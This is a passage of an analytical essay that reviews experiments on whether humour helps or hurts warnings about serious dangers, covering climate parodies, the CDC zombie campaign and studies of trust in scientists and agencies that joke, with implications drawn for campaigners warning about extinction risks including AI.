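| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.13 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| Perceived risk | 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.23 |
| Support for low-carbon policies | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Intention to take part in activism | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Intention to cut one's own emissions | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

The parody made people slightly more worried about climate change, raising perceived risk by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. If 50 people in 100 would otherwise have been above some level of concern, about 56 would be after watching it. Even this small effect could still be due to chance, because testing five outcomes gives five chances of a lucky result. A common correction requires a *p*-value below 0.01 for each outcome. Neither result for the parody meets that standard, though all the effects of awe do.

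The comparison between awe and parody is unusually well controlled, since both groups saw the same pictures and little changed except the soundtrack and one word at the end. People who heard music were more supportive of climate policies and more willing to act than people who heard jokes, but the two groups did not differ detectably in perceived risk. A campaigner with good footage of the natural world would therefore probably do better to set it to music than to jokes, at least if the aim is to get people to act.

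A different comedian or a better script might have made the parody more persuasive. On a seven-point scale of amusement, it scored 4.10, only slightly above the 3.69 for the control videos of travel tips and factory footage (*d* of about 0.3). However, the awe videos amused people least (2.67) and persuaded them most.

These jokes also avoided the hardest problem for a warning, because they did not make fun of the threat. That may be why perceived risk rose in a sample averaging 44 years old, whereas the funny forecast lowered it among people over 26, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The equivalent for extinction would be a funny film about human beings that ended by asking viewers to help prevent their extinction. It would be unlikely to trivialise the danger, but it would explain very little about it.

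Skurka and colleagues had expected the parody to work only on Democrats. Instead, it raised belief in climate change among Republicans and perceived risk among Democrats, and had no detectable effect on Independents. This pattern is strange enough to suggest that chance played a part. Still, the parody didn't make fun of any political group, and Republicans did not react against it.

Late-night television usually has a political target. *Kimmel on Climate* (2019), by Skurka, Niederdeppe and Nabi, describes an experiment with a climate segment from *Jimmy Kimmel Live!*. The researchers showed young adults in the United States edited versions of the segment, with and without the humour and with and without the indignation. Removing the humour helped to close the gap in perceived risk between Republicans and Democrats. Extinction doesn't yet divide people so neatly by party, but a campaigner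 could help to make it do so by making jokes about only one side.

Mockery can make the danger a premise of the joke. PsyPost's *Watching The Daily Show and The Colbert Report* describes an experiment in which 424 young adults watched a one-minute clip from one of those two satirical programmes or from *Finding Bigfoot*. In the Colbert clip, the host accused President Obama of pushing a "radical prosurvival agenda", a joke viewers can't get without seeing that survival is at stake. PsyPost reports that the satire made people more certain that climate change is real. But a programme about Bigfoot contains no information about the climate, so the facts in the satirical clips could have produced this result without the jokes.

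Campaigners would most like to reach people who dismiss the danger altogether. McKasy, Cacciatore and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging the dismissive*, studied how mirth, anger and hope affected support for action on global warming, using messages with different types of humour. People reported about the same amount of mirth whichever message they saw, so the experiment can't show what happens when a message amuses this audience more. Hope did affect support, but how much depended on how concerned people already were about the climate. This is weak evidence in favour of explaining what can be done before joking.

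*Seeing the funny side* (2023), a review by Skurka and Cunningham, concludes that environmental humour mostly succeeds in changing attention and perceptions, has less influence on behaviour, and has the most effect on people with little interest in the subject. But Walter and colleagues found that humour related to the subject worked better on people who were already involved in it. Both findings could be right. Uninterested people have the most room to become more attentive, while involved people may be better able to understand a joke's point. A campaigner would then need to decide whether a joke is meant to attract new listeners or persuade existing ones.

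### Who picks the funny video?

In all these experiments the researchers decided what people watched. In 2022 Skurka and a different group of colleagues studied selective exposure by letting young adults choose between funny, frightening and informational climate videos. Kenealy reports that the funny video was the most popular, but that over a third of participants chose the informational one.

Those two facts limit how large humour's advantage could have been. If more than a third of people chose the informational video, fewer than two thirds can have chosen the funny one. The funny video therefore attracted less than twice as many people as the informational one, and probably much less than that, since some chose the frightening video. This is far smaller than the 200-fold gap between ControlAI's own channel and its paid collaboration, though the creator's existing audience probably accounts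 for most of that gap. A platform that recommends whatever people click on could turn a modest preference into a large difference in views, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Conservatives and women both preferred the funny video to the informational one. Kenealy takes the conservatives' preference as a sign that humour is a gateway for people who lack interest in an issue or don't believe in it. But both groups also preferred the frightening video to the informational one, so emotion of any kind may have attracted them.

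People are also willing to share frightening material. Penn State's *Doom and gloom climate news may scare also encourage audiences* reports that people who saw more threatening climate headlines were generally more willing to share the information than people who saw milder ones. In *Effects of Fear and Humor Appeals in Public Service Announcements*, which concerned the dangers of buying medicines through social media, frightening announcements made people want to share, like and comment more than funny ones did, although people preferred the funny ones and showed less reactance to them.

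Every option in the 2022 experiment was about the climate, so it can't show whether a joke attracts people who would otherwise watch something else, such as football. NewsLab describes two experiments on climate news by Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart. In one, participants could choose only among articles about climate change. In the other, those articles competed with other news. The researchers varied whether stories emphasised themes such as economics or morality. Campaigners need an experiment of the second kind that tests jokes about a catastrophe, but nobody seems to have run one.

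Whether people choose a video also affects how they respond to it. A 2025 paper by Skurka and three colleagues in *Science Communication* examines forced and chosen viewing of emotional climate messages. The usual explanation for a difference between the two is that people who choose a programme differ from those who avoid it. *The Consequences of Forced Versus Selected Political Media Exposure* (2019) proposes that the same person may also react differently to a programme they chose than to one they had to watch. To separate these explanations, the researchers asked 1,967 American adults what they would like to watch, then randomly assigned whether they had a choice in a later session.

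The age pattern in the forecast experiments shows how much the first explanation could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funny video raises perceived risk by 0.2 points among people under 22 and lowers it by 0.2 points among people over 26. A researcher who shows it to equal numbers of each will find an average effect of zero. But if the younger group makes up 80% of the people who click on it, the average among real viewers is

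$$0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.12$$

points upwards. If the older group makes up 80%, the same video lowers perceived risk by 0.12 points. Neither campaigner would learn this from the experiment's average.

### When does a bigger audience make up for a weaker message?

Suppose that a serious video reaches $N$ people and has an average effect of $e$ on each of them. A funny version reaches $k$ times as many people but loses a share $s$ of its effect on each. The total effect of the serious video is $Ne$ and that of the funny one is $kN(1-s)e$, so the funny one does more good only when

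$$k(1-s) > 1$$

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people watch the serious video and it persuades 2% of them, or 200 people. The funny version triples the audience but is 40% less persuasive, so it persuades 1.2% of 30,000 viewers, or 360 people. If it increased the audience by only half, to 15,000, it would persuade 180 people, fewer than the serious video.

If humour doubles the audience, a message can lose up to half of its persuasive effect per viewer and still be worthwhile, and if the audience is ten times as large, it can lose up to nine tenths. The funny video in the 2022 experiment attracted less than twice as many people as the informational one, so a message that gained that much audience from humour would have to keep more than half of its effect per viewer.

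The answer also depends on which effect the campaigner cares about. In the 2016 forecast experiment, humour and fear both increased activism intentions, so choosing humour over fear may have sacrificed little on that outcome. The funny forecast had no direct effect on perceived risk, so $s$ equals 1 for that outcome and no audience is large enough to compensate. If a joke trivialises the danger, $s$ is greater than 1 and every additional viewer makes things worse.

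A social media campaign tried to get people ready for real disasters by explaining how to prepare for a zombie apocalypse. *Communicating with children and adolescents about the risk of natural disasters* describes it as a viral hit. But when the researchers Fraustino and Ma tested the approach, the humorous message produced weaker intentions to prepare and to look for more information than messages without humour. The joke seems to have increased the audience but reduced the effect on each person. Nobody can observe how many people a serious version would have reached, so it is unclear whether the humour helped overall.

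The sum leaves out several things that could change the answer. It treats the extra viewers as if they were like the original ones, when the whole purpose of the joke is to bring in different people. If the $N$ people who would have watched anyway each lose a share $s$ of the effect, and the newcomers each gain an average of $e_{\text{new}}$, humour pays when

$$(k-1)\,e_{\text{new}} > s\,e$$

If humour doubles the audience but reduces the video's effect on the original viewers by 40%, the total effect stays the same as long as the newcomers respond 40% as strongly as the original viewers did to the serious video. They may easily do so if humour does most for people with little interest in the subject, as Skurka and Cunningham concluded, but not if they came for the jokes and discount the rest.

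Adding up viewers also assumes that they all count equally. Ten thousand people who become slightly more concerned about extinction may achieve less than one legislator's adviser who reads a dull report to the end. The sum covers only one video, too. If a joke makes the speaker less credible, it will also weaken the next serious warning, and the larger the joke's audience, the more people will be affected.

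## Experiments on whether a joke makes a problem seem less serious

A joke in a warning does harm if it leaves people less worried than before, however many people it reaches. Benign violation theory gives some reason to expect this effect, since it holds that people laugh at a threat only when it also seems harmless. *Not a Problem* (McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach, 2015) tested this with pairs of public service announcements, one funny and one serious, on the same subject. In one pair, the funny announcement compared driving drunk to kicking a sleeping grizzly bear, and the serious one showed a mother and child crying as police told them that the father was dead. People who saw the funny announcement in a pair judged the issue less important to solve than people who saw the serious one.

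The effect did not reappear when one of the three researchers used the same films again. For the doctoral dissertation *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices*, Schiro (2016) showed each of 491 American adults one of the twenty films, which covered ten subjects from adoption to obesity. On a seven-point scale, people rated the seriousness of the problem at 5.29 after a funny film and 5.32 after a serious one. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and the true drop is unlikely to be more than about a fifth of a point. People were also about equally willing to learn more about the problem or give three dollars to an organisation working on it (3.78 after a funny film, 3.65 after a serious one).

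### How liking can hide trivialisation

Schiro suspected that two effects were cancelling out. People liked the funny films more than the serious ones (5.11 against 4.45), and people who liked a film more also thought the problem more serious and were more willing to act. After statistical adjustment for liking, people rated the problem less serious when the films were funny (5.19) than when they were serious (5.43).

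Mediation analysis can estimate how much each possible route contributed to the total difference in willingness to act. The table groups Schiro's estimates, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Route from the joke to willingness to act | Effect |
|---|---|
| The film is funnier, so people like it more | +0.92 |
| The film is funnier, so the problem seems less serious | −0.17 |
| Among equally amused people, those who saw a funny film like it less | −0.55 |
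| Other routes, none distinguishable from zero | −0.07 |
| Total | +0.13 |

In these figures, trivialisation cancels less than a fifth of the gain from liking, although Schiro concludes that the two effects offset each other. Much more of the gain disappears because people liked the funny films less than equally amusing serious ones. Schiro thinks the funny films may have been less well made. Another possibility is that people who found a comic film no more amusing than a serious one were annoyed by its failed jokes.

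It is also doubtful that liking a film persuades anyone. People may like a film about drunk driving because they already care about the problem. In another of the dissertation's experiments, Schiro tried to change liking directly by asking 178 students to list eight reasons why they liked or disliked an advertisement. Students who listed reasons for liking it did like it more (4.67 against 3.86), but they were no more concerned about the problem and no more ready to act. Schiro suspects that the sample was too small. But if liking has no effect, there was no persuasive benefit for trivialisation to offset, and the simplest reading of the film study is that the jokes made little difference either way.

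Schiro also compared funny films with heartwarming ones that people liked equally. Eighty-one students rated the problem's seriousness at 5.03 after a funny film and 5.55 after a heartwarming one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But they didn't find the funny films clearly funnier (4.24 against 3.67), so the gap in seriousness ratings may be due more to the heartwarming films than to the jokes. Similarly, awe persuaded people better than parody did in the climate experiment.

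Schiro pooled the three experiments in the dissertation that compared humorous messages with other kinds, and found a correlation of −0.04 between humour and how serious the problem seemed, and −0.06 between humour and intentions to act. Neither differs reliably from zero. If 50 people in 100 intended to act after a serious message, a correlation of −0.06 means about 45 would after a funny one, with a plausible range from 40 to 51. Walter and colleagues' average across all topics would give 57. Humour may therefore work less well for social problems than for most topics, even if it does no great harm.

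### What people did afterwards

McGraw and colleagues' other experiment measured behaviour. They worked with a non-profit organisation that wanted young adults to know more about sexual health, and found that funny announcements were less effective than a serious one at getting people to look for health information.

The films seem to be ones that McGraw and Warner describe making with the National Campaign to Prevent Teen and Unplanned Pregnancy. In the campaign's original film, a spokesman loses his temper while reciting grim statistics about birth control. McGraw and Warner feared that this would make fun of the people the campaign was trying to reach, so they helped to make a serious version and two gentler comic ones, which teased a crew member or the audience. A stand-up comedian worked on them, so it is harder to blame the results on weak material here than in most of these experiments.

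This result is worrying for campaigners, because a joke is supposed to lead people to a serious argument by getting them to look something up. That is probably the most campaigners can expect from a stranger who has just heard about extinction for the first time.

Schiro measured something similar without changing the message. All 178 students saw the same poster against texting while driving, which showed a tombstone engraved with the dead driver's last text, "#YOLO" (you only live once). Some students listed four reasons why the poster was serious, some listed four reasons why it was funny, and others listed two of each. Of those who listed only reasons why it was serious, 68% asked to learn about phone apps that discourage texting at the wheel, compared with 49% of the rest. About a third of each group chose to sign a pledge. But the task barely changed how funny students found the poster,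 and anyone who has to think of four reasons why a danger is serious is partly persuading themselves. The result therefore supports asking an audience to think about a danger more strongly than it supports avoiding jokes about it.

### The zombie apocalypse

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began its zombie campaign in May 2011. In *Preparedness 101*, a post on the agency's blog, Khan (2011) told readers they could prepare for a zombie apocalypse and added, "You may laugh now". The advice that followed was ordinary and would also prepare people for a hurricane: pack an emergency kit, and choose two family meeting places, one near home and one farther away.

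The agency's yearly preparedness campaign usually attracted "little more than a yawn", according to the case study *Zombies Gone Viral*. The National Communication Association's *Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change?* (2015) reports that the blog usually got about 80 page views an hour, or about 13,000 a week. In the week after the zombie post, it got 2,324,517, about 170 times as many. The campaign's manager said the goal was to raise awareness, and by that standard it succeeded.

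Fraustino and Ma (2015), in *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign*, randomly assigned university students to read either the zombie post or the same post with natural disasters in place of the zombies. Students who read the zombie version had weaker intentions to prepare on all four measures, including getting a kit and making a plan. *The persuasive efficacy of real versus salient hazard scenarios* describes another experiment, in which a message about a real natural hazard produced better attitudes, more careful thought and stronger intentions to prepare than a similar message about zombies.

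These experiments are the nearest tests of a comic message about the end of the world, but replacing zombies with floods both removes the joke and substitutes a real danger for an imaginary one. People may be unwilling to prepare for zombies simply because zombies don't exist. An experiment that compared a funny post about floods with a serious one would separate the two explanations.

The distinction matters more for some extinction risks than for others. If the fiction did the damage, someone warning about engineered pandemics can avoid it by joking about real laboratories. That is harder for someone warning that machines may kill everyone, because many people know that story only from films and may already class it with zombies. *Halloween advice* (English and Gaulkin, 2023), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear war and other catastrophes, also used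 the zombie apocalypse, as a metaphor for a future pandemic or war. That may work for readers who already take those dangers seriously, as most of the magazine's readers presumably do.

Cheek (2020), in *Zombie Ent(r)ailments In Risk Communication*, argues that the CDC's apocalyptic framing undermined its educational aims. Cheek analysed the rhetoric and did not measure readers' responses, but the argument is consistent with the students' weaker intentions.

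The National Communication Association's article suggests that the campaign may have reduced some young people's already low intentions to prepare. The student experiment can't show this, because it lacked a group that read neither post. The zombie post reached 170 times the usual audience, so it could do more good overall than a usual post even if it were only about 0.6% as effective per reader. But if reading it was worse than reading no post at all, the larger audience increased the harm.

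### Jokes that fall flat

In Schiro's film study, viewers liked a comic film more than the average serious film only if they rated it above about 4.0 out of seven for humour. Those who rated it below about 2.7 liked it less, and between those scores there was no clear difference. A rise from 1 to 2 on the humour scale did not increase liking, but each further point increased it by more than the last.

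The vaccination experiment by Richards and colleagues points the same way. The ball-pit joke directly raised reactance by 0.33, while each extra point of funniness went with only 0.07 less. To break even, the joke would have had to raise the post's funniness by

$$\frac{0.33}{0.07} \approx 4.7$$

points. Posts without the joke scored 2.08 for funniness, so posts with it would have had to score about 6.8 out of seven. They actually scored 4.08. The calculation assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that amusement causes the drop in reactance, neither of which the experiment established. Even so, the target is so high that most campaigners should assume they will miss it.

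An insistent tone may make a joke less funny. The joke raised funniness by 2.48 points when the rest of the post was polite, but by only 1.60 when the post told people that they "MUST" get vaccinated, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Warnings about extinction often end with a demand, which may likewise weaken a joke meant to soften it.

### Does the discounting wear off?

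Walter and colleagues' pooled studies did not support the sleeper effect, in which a message that people first dismiss as a joke persuades them later. But Schiro cites experiments by Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) as initial evidence for it. In the first, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the monologue funnier tended to like Maher more, follow the monologue more closely and argue with it less. They also tended to discount it more as a joke. Less counterarguing and more discounting therefore do seem to occur together, though they push opinion in opposite directions.

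Next, 204 undergraduates read funny or serious versions of a message about medical research and the profit motive, based on a routine by the comedian Chris Rock. Students discounted the funny versions more than the serious ones, though they gave both about the same amount of thought. At first the funny versions were no more persuasive than the serious ones, but their relative persuasiveness had increased after a week. Recall was about 62% for the funny versions and 39% for the serious ones, so the jokes may have helped simply by being memorable. Schiro describes the evidence for the sleeper effect as partial.

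The researchers also had trouble writing serious versions of the jokes for comparison. In one monologue, Maher argued that gun laws should cover only the guns that existed when the Founding Fathers were alive, so Americans could carry muskets. Without the humour, this is just a bad argument. Jokes about extinction present the same difficulty. The serious version of the lawyers joke is an observation about liability that no campaigner would bother to make.

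In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín pooled studies of messages that came with a reason to doubt them, such as an untrustworthy source. These messages became more persuasive over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubt made a strong first impression. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for doubt only after hearing it.

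Comic warnings rarely meet these conditions. Audiences usually know from the start that they are watching comedy, and the uninterested people whom jokes are meant to attract are the least motivated to think about the warning.

### Dangers that people don't yet believe in

Nearly all the problems in these experiments were ones that people already recognised, which could explain another of Schiro's results. In a separate experiment, 235 people saw tombstone posters with either funny last texts, such as "100 mph and texting, #yolo", or serious ones, such as "Be there soon". The funny posters were less frightening (3.41 against 4.15) and less sad, yet both groups rated the seriousness of the problem at 5.66. So a joke about death can reduce fear without making the danger seem less serious. But people already know that looking at a phone while driving is dangerous, whereas a warning about AI first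 has to convince them that there is a danger.

In several of the theories of fear that Schiro reviews, people first decide whether there is a problem, and consider what to do about it only if they think there is. If so, a joke that makes people less likely to see a problem would do more damage to an unfamiliar warning than to a familiar one, however good the speaker's proposed remedy.

A simple model of how people learn from a speaker's tone gives a more precise answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speakers joke in one in ten warnings about serious dangers and in four in ten warnings about trivial ones. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears a joke should multiply the odds that the danger is serious by

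$$\frac{0.1}{0.4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Someone 99% sure that drunk driving is a serious danger would still be 96% sure. Someone 50% sure that extinction from AI is a serious danger would fall to 20%, and someone only 2% sure would fall to 0.5%.

On this account, trivialisation is a danger mainly with undecided listeners, who are also the ones most worth persuading. Committed sceptics have almost no concern to lose, so a joke that fails with them is mostly a missed opportunity. Campaigners addressing an undecided audience therefore can't take reassurance from the near-absence of trivialisation in Schiro's experiments, although no experiment has yet measured how much larger the effect would be with such an audience.

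In the model, a joke lowers the listener's estimate of the danger only because it hints that the danger is trivial. It should lower that estimate much less if the speaker has already made clear that they think the danger is real and explained why. This favours making the case before joking. A clip that contains only the joke leaves the viewer to guess whether its maker is worried.

A calming joke may help people who are already frightened. Schiro cites research suggesting that humour can make a frightening problem feel safe enough to think about. People who are scared but see nothing they can do often cope by denying the danger, and extinction seems likely to provoke that response. But a joke wouldn't have this benefit for people who think the risk is science fiction, because they aren't afraid of it.

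## Experiments on whether a joke costs the speaker trust

A joke that doesn't make the danger seem smaller could still make people trust the speaker less. *Wit meets wisdom* (Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a warning about AI. In October 2020, the researchers showed 2,212 American adults a screenshot of a Twitter conversation that began with a cartoon about AI posted by a fictional scientist, Dr Jamie Devon. They randomly assigned each person to see a cartoon with gentle satire, a humanised machine or both, or a version that gave the same information without a joke.

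The cartoons were about self-driving cars, and comments from two invented users raised the subject of job losses. The experiment came two years before ChatGPT, when most people were less worried about AI. Frank and colleagues left out harsh satire because they thought it might backfire. The experiment therefore shows how people react to mild jokes about a problem much less serious than extinction.

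Participants used seven-point scales to rate how funny the conversation was, how likeable Devon seemed, and whether the conversation was an appropriate and legitimate source of science information. The legitimacy rating is the closest measure of source credibility, but it applies to the conversation rather than to Devon's expertise or honesty. It averaged 3.39, below the midpoint of the scale, so participants had a low opinion of Twitter as a place to learn science.

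The version without a joke scored about 4.3 for amusement. Satire and the humanised machine each added 0.32 points, and the two together added 0.53. For each extra point of amusement, people rated Devon 0.48 points higher on liking and 0.46 points higher on legitimacy, on average. Frank and colleagues conclude that amusement can improve people's opinion of a scientist. But among people who were equally amused, those who saw a joke gave lower ratings than those who saw the plain version. The table adds the two effects together.

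| Cartoon | Outcome | Effect through amusement | Effect among equally amused people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle satire | Liking | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Humanised machine | Liking | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Both | Liking | +0.25 | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| Gentle satire | Legitimacy | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Humanised machine | Legitimacy | +0.15 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Both | Legitimacy | +0.24 | −0.33 | −0.09 |

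With about 550 people per version, none of these totals is clearly different from zero. Devon gained nothing overall by joking and lost little, if anything. That is mildly reassuring for a scientist who wants to joke about AI, but it doesn't support the *Discover* magazine headline "Adding a Spark of Humor to Science Communication May Build Trust". In the article, Frank says more cautiously that humour helps scientists "only if people think they're funny".

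### Does amusement improve people's opinion of the speaker?

The experiment can't show that humour caused the better opinions of the scientist, as Physics Today also reports. As in the vaccination experiment, the researchers couldn't randomise who found the joke funny, and people who already like scientists may both laugh more at a scientist's cartoon and rate the scientist more highly.

Frank and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing the reverse order, in which the joke makes people like Devon and liking Devon makes the cartoon seem funnier. They found no support for it, but that result was inevitable because the joke had almost no effect on liking. The estimate multiplies that effect by the association between liking and amusement, so it would have been close to zero even if the association were strong.

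The negative half may also be partly an illusion. Someone who finds a plain fact about self-driving cars as amusing as most people find the joke is probably fond of science, or generous with ratings, and would have rated Devon highly anyway. Comparing that person with a typical reader of the joke makes the joke look harmful even if it had no effect. The same problem may exaggerate the harm in the vaccination experiment and in Schiro's film study, where, among equally amused people, those who saw the funny version also responded worse. The totals avoid this problem because they compare whole, randomly assigned groups.

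*Following Science on Social Media* (Yeo, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment with funnier material, showed 1,524 Americans a post by the same fictional Dr Devon. In the pun, one atom thinks it has lost an electron, another asks whether it is sure, and the first replies, "Yes, I'm positive." The post with both the pun and faces drawn on the atoms was 1.68 points more amusing than a plain science fact, about three times the gain from the best AI cartoon. Its total effect on liking, calculated in the same way, was about +0.20, only just distinguishable from zero. The pun alone and the faces alone made almost no difference to liking. None of the three versions made people noticeably keener overall to follow science on social media, and the experiment didn't measure trust.

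People who answered more of seven science questions correctly found the pun funnier. The estimates imply that the full joke added about 0.7 points of amusement for someone who got every question wrong and 2.5 for someone who got them all right. Jokes that only insiders understand may therefore do little for a campaigner's standing with newcomers. The lawyers joke is safer in this respect because nearly everyone knows what lawyers do.

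### When a scientist uses satire

Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, tested the harsh satire that the AI experiment left out. They randomly assigned 723 people to hear a scientist talk about enhanced geothermal systems, a renewable energy technology, with gentle, harsh or no satire. According to the University of Utah's *New Study Explores How Satirical Humor Affects Trust in Scientists*, science comedy writers supplied the jokes, so the material was probably better than most researchers could write.

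People trusted the scientist less after either kind of satire. A conference summary of the same experiment, *Satire and perceived trustworthiness in communicating about renewable energy*, reports that people found the gentle and harsh versions about equally funny, and funnier than the plain one. The loss of trust was smaller among people who found the clip funnier. Listeners also found both satirical versions more aggressive, and those who heard more aggression trusted the scientist less. The aggression may have reduced trust, as the researchers suggest, but people who distrust a speaker may also be quicker to hear hostility in a joke.

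Surprisingly, gentle satire lowered trust in the scientist here but had no clear effect in the AI experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that Frank and colleagues didn't ask whether Devon was trustworthy. In *Communicating about renewable energy with satire*, Freiling, Cacciatore and colleagues (2024) again used clips about geothermal energy, but asked how credible the message was rather than the speaker. Harsh satire lowered the message's credibility, and gentle satire had no effect on it. People who found the message more credible were also more willing to use the information in discussions or change their behaviour because of it.

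If both results hold, a scientist who uses gentle satire becomes a little less trusted without making the message less believable. That loss of trust might be acceptable in a single video by someone the viewer will never see again, but it would matter more for a scientist who hopes to advise a government next year.

Geothermal energy is a less frightening subject than extinction, and it has no obvious villain. People who already believe a company is risking everyone's lives might think aggression towards it is justified. Newcomers, who don't yet believe this, might notice only the aggression.

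### When a government agency jokes

Essary, Lu and Cushing (2026) measured trustworthiness, expertise and liking separately in *When government science organizations violate expectations*, so their experiment is the most informative of these about credibility. In January 2025 they showed 798 American adults posts from an invented Department of Wildlife Conservation about climate change, human-caused wildfires, or encounters between people and wild animals. Some participants saw a humorous post that imagined the reader doing something bad for wildlife, followed by emoji showing an embarrassed or shocked reaction, and then a second post that gave the facts. The others saw only the factual post.

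The joke lowered ratings of the agency's trustworthiness by 0.35 points and its expertise by 0.37 on seven-point scales, each about a quarter of a standard deviation. Liking barely changed (+0.01). If 50 people in 100 would have rated the agency above a given level of trustworthiness after the plain post, about 40 would after the joke.

Essary and colleagues explain the losses with expectancy violations theory, in which people judge a speaker by whether a surprise is pleasant. Readers found the jokes much less normal for a government science organisation (a difference of 1.50 points) and a slightly less pleasant surprise (0.30). In the mediation analysis, these reactions accounted for a drop of 0.54 in trustworthiness, while the rest of the jokes' effect raised it by 0.18. For liking, the corresponding effects were −0.56 and +0.55, so they roughly cancelled out.

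If that account is right, an agency that joked regularly might lose less trust each time. But two of the statements used to measure surprise were that the post was "appropriate for a government science organization" and that it was "highly inappropriate". People who call a post inappropriate are already criticising the organisation that wrote it, so their lower trust in it doesn't show that the surprise came first.

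The losses also differed between subjects. The table shows total effects, calculated from the separate estimates, alongside how much the joke increased amusement in a pilot study with different people.

| Subject of the post | Added amusement in pilot | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.89 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.27 |
| Wildfires | 1.55 | −0.32 | −0.37 | +0.11 |
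| Encounters with wildlife | 1.94 | −0.13 | −0.38 | +0.08 |

The agency lost the least trust with the funniest joke, but its reputation for expertise still suffered. With only about 265 people per subject, each figure in the last three columns could be off by about a third of a point, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Climate change is also the most political of the three subjects, which may have hurt that joke's results as much as the weakness of the joke itself.

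*The Differential Effects of Humor on Three Scientific Issues*, by Yeo, Su and colleagues, also found that climate jokes had different effects. With AI and microbiomes (communities of microbes), the type of humour affected how amused people were, and the effect on their willingness to engage with such content depended on how much they generally enjoy humour. Jokes about global warming didn't have the same effect on engagement. AI was much less familiar to the public than climate change at the time. It has since become more prominent and contentious, so a joke about it today might do worse than Devon's did in 2020.

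### When the joke makes the speaker look competent

Research on ordinary conversation is more encouraging. For *Risky Business*, Bitterly, Brooks and Schweitzer (2017) ran eight experiments on how jokes affect status, meaning how much respect and esteem a person gets from others. In one, 160 people listened to a man working for the researchers read out a recommendation for a pet waste removal service. In half the sessions he added a joke, that the cleaners hadn't even been upset to find out he didn't have a pet. Listeners rated him more competent when he told the joke (5.32 against 4.90 out of seven) and gave him higher status (5.03 against 4.43).

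In a similar experiment about Swiss holidays, people divided 25 points among possible leaders for a group task. They gave the speaker 6.66 points when he joked that the flag was "a big plus" and 4.85 when he didn't. So a short, harmless joke can make a stranger seem more capable as well as more likeable, although neither speaker was asking people to believe something alarming.

Other people's reactions to a joke also affect how competent the speaker seems. In another experiment, 274 people read about a job candidate who was asked about the next five years and joked about celebrating the anniversary of the question. They rated the candidate's competence at 5.21 if the interviewer laughed and 4.63 if the interviewer sat in silence, compared with 4.73 for a serious answer. A campaigner may therefore come across better telling the same joke to a host who laughs than alone in front of a camera.

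An inappropriate joke did much more damage. When a candidate answered a question about wanting a challenging position with "That's what she said!", readers rated the candidate's competence at 3.92 if the interviewer laughed and 3.27 if not, compared with 5.08 for a serious answer. The joke also made the candidate seem slightly more confident. Seeming confident but incompetent would hurt someone warning about extinction, because the audience is deciding whether to trust their judgement.

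Being funny doesn't make up for being inappropriate. Two of the jokes in the final experiment had scored almost the same for funniness in a pilot study (4.94 and 4.97), but one had scored 4.86 for appropriateness and the other 2.62. When the jokes succeeded, the teller's status was 4.84 after the appropriate one and 3.61 after the inappropriate one, compared with 3.94 with no joke.

The risk from a joke that fails is harder to judge. In three of four comparisons, an appropriate joke that failed did no clear harm to the teller's status, but in the fourth, status fell from 3.94 to 3.27. Alison Wood Brooks, one of the researchers, argues in Literary Hub's *Laugh a Little* that people overestimate how often humour goes badly. Her argument is useful for conversation, where most mistakes are small and a speaker can recover, but it applies less well to a video, where a million people may see the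 same mistake.

Whether a joke about extinction seems appropriate probably depends on who hears it. In the Harvard Gazette (2016), Maurice Schweitzer, another of the researchers, contrasts joking about the September 11 attacks, which crosses a line, with joking about the War of 1812, which feels benign because so much time has passed. Extinction hasn't happened, so it may seem as remote as 1812 to a sceptic, but perhaps not to someone who believes their children may die of it. A campaigner could therefore amuse strangers while looking flippant to people who already take the danger seriously.

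### Why the results disagree

In advertising research, humour made the source less credible and did not make people like the advertiser more. The wildlife agency's results look much the same. But the strangers in the laboratory seemed more competent after joking, and Devon's standing hardly changed.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Researchers who asked only about liking would have concluded that the agency's jokes were harmless. Yeo and colleagues measured only liking in the atom experiment, so their result isn't evidence that joking leaves a scientist's credibility intact. But the choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement, because Bitterly and colleagues asked about competence, which is close to expertise, and found that ratings of competence rose.

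The kind of speaker probably matters as well. People expect a government agency to be formal, but they have few expectations of a stranger reading out a review. In Adetola's *Satire in Science Communication*, Isabelle Freiling makes a similar point about scientists, from whom audiences may expect neutrality. She says the same joke might be received very differently from a comedian, though her experiment didn't include one. Surprise doesn't explain well why advertisers lose credibility, because viewers are used to funny advertisements.

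Evidence is mixed on whether the effect of humour depends on the speaker's identity. Fortune (2025) reports research in which audiences often judged women who used humour in presentations to be less capable and lower in status than men. *Humor can increase perceived communicator effectiveness regardless of race, gender, and expertise*, by Yeo, Becker and colleagues, reaches a more hopeful conclusion, though its full title adds the condition "If you're funny enough". Joking in a warning about extinction may therefore be riskier for a woman than for a man, but perhaps not if the joke is good.

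Funnier jokes seem to reduce trust less. People who enjoyed the geothermal satire lost less trust in the scientist, and the agency's funniest post did the least damage to the agency's trustworthiness. However, both kinds of satire lowered trust on average, even though they were funnier than the plain clip, and an inappropriate joke didn't help even when it made people laugh. A campaigner can't rely on being funny enough to avoid losing trust, especially with an audience that doesn't yet know why the subject matters.

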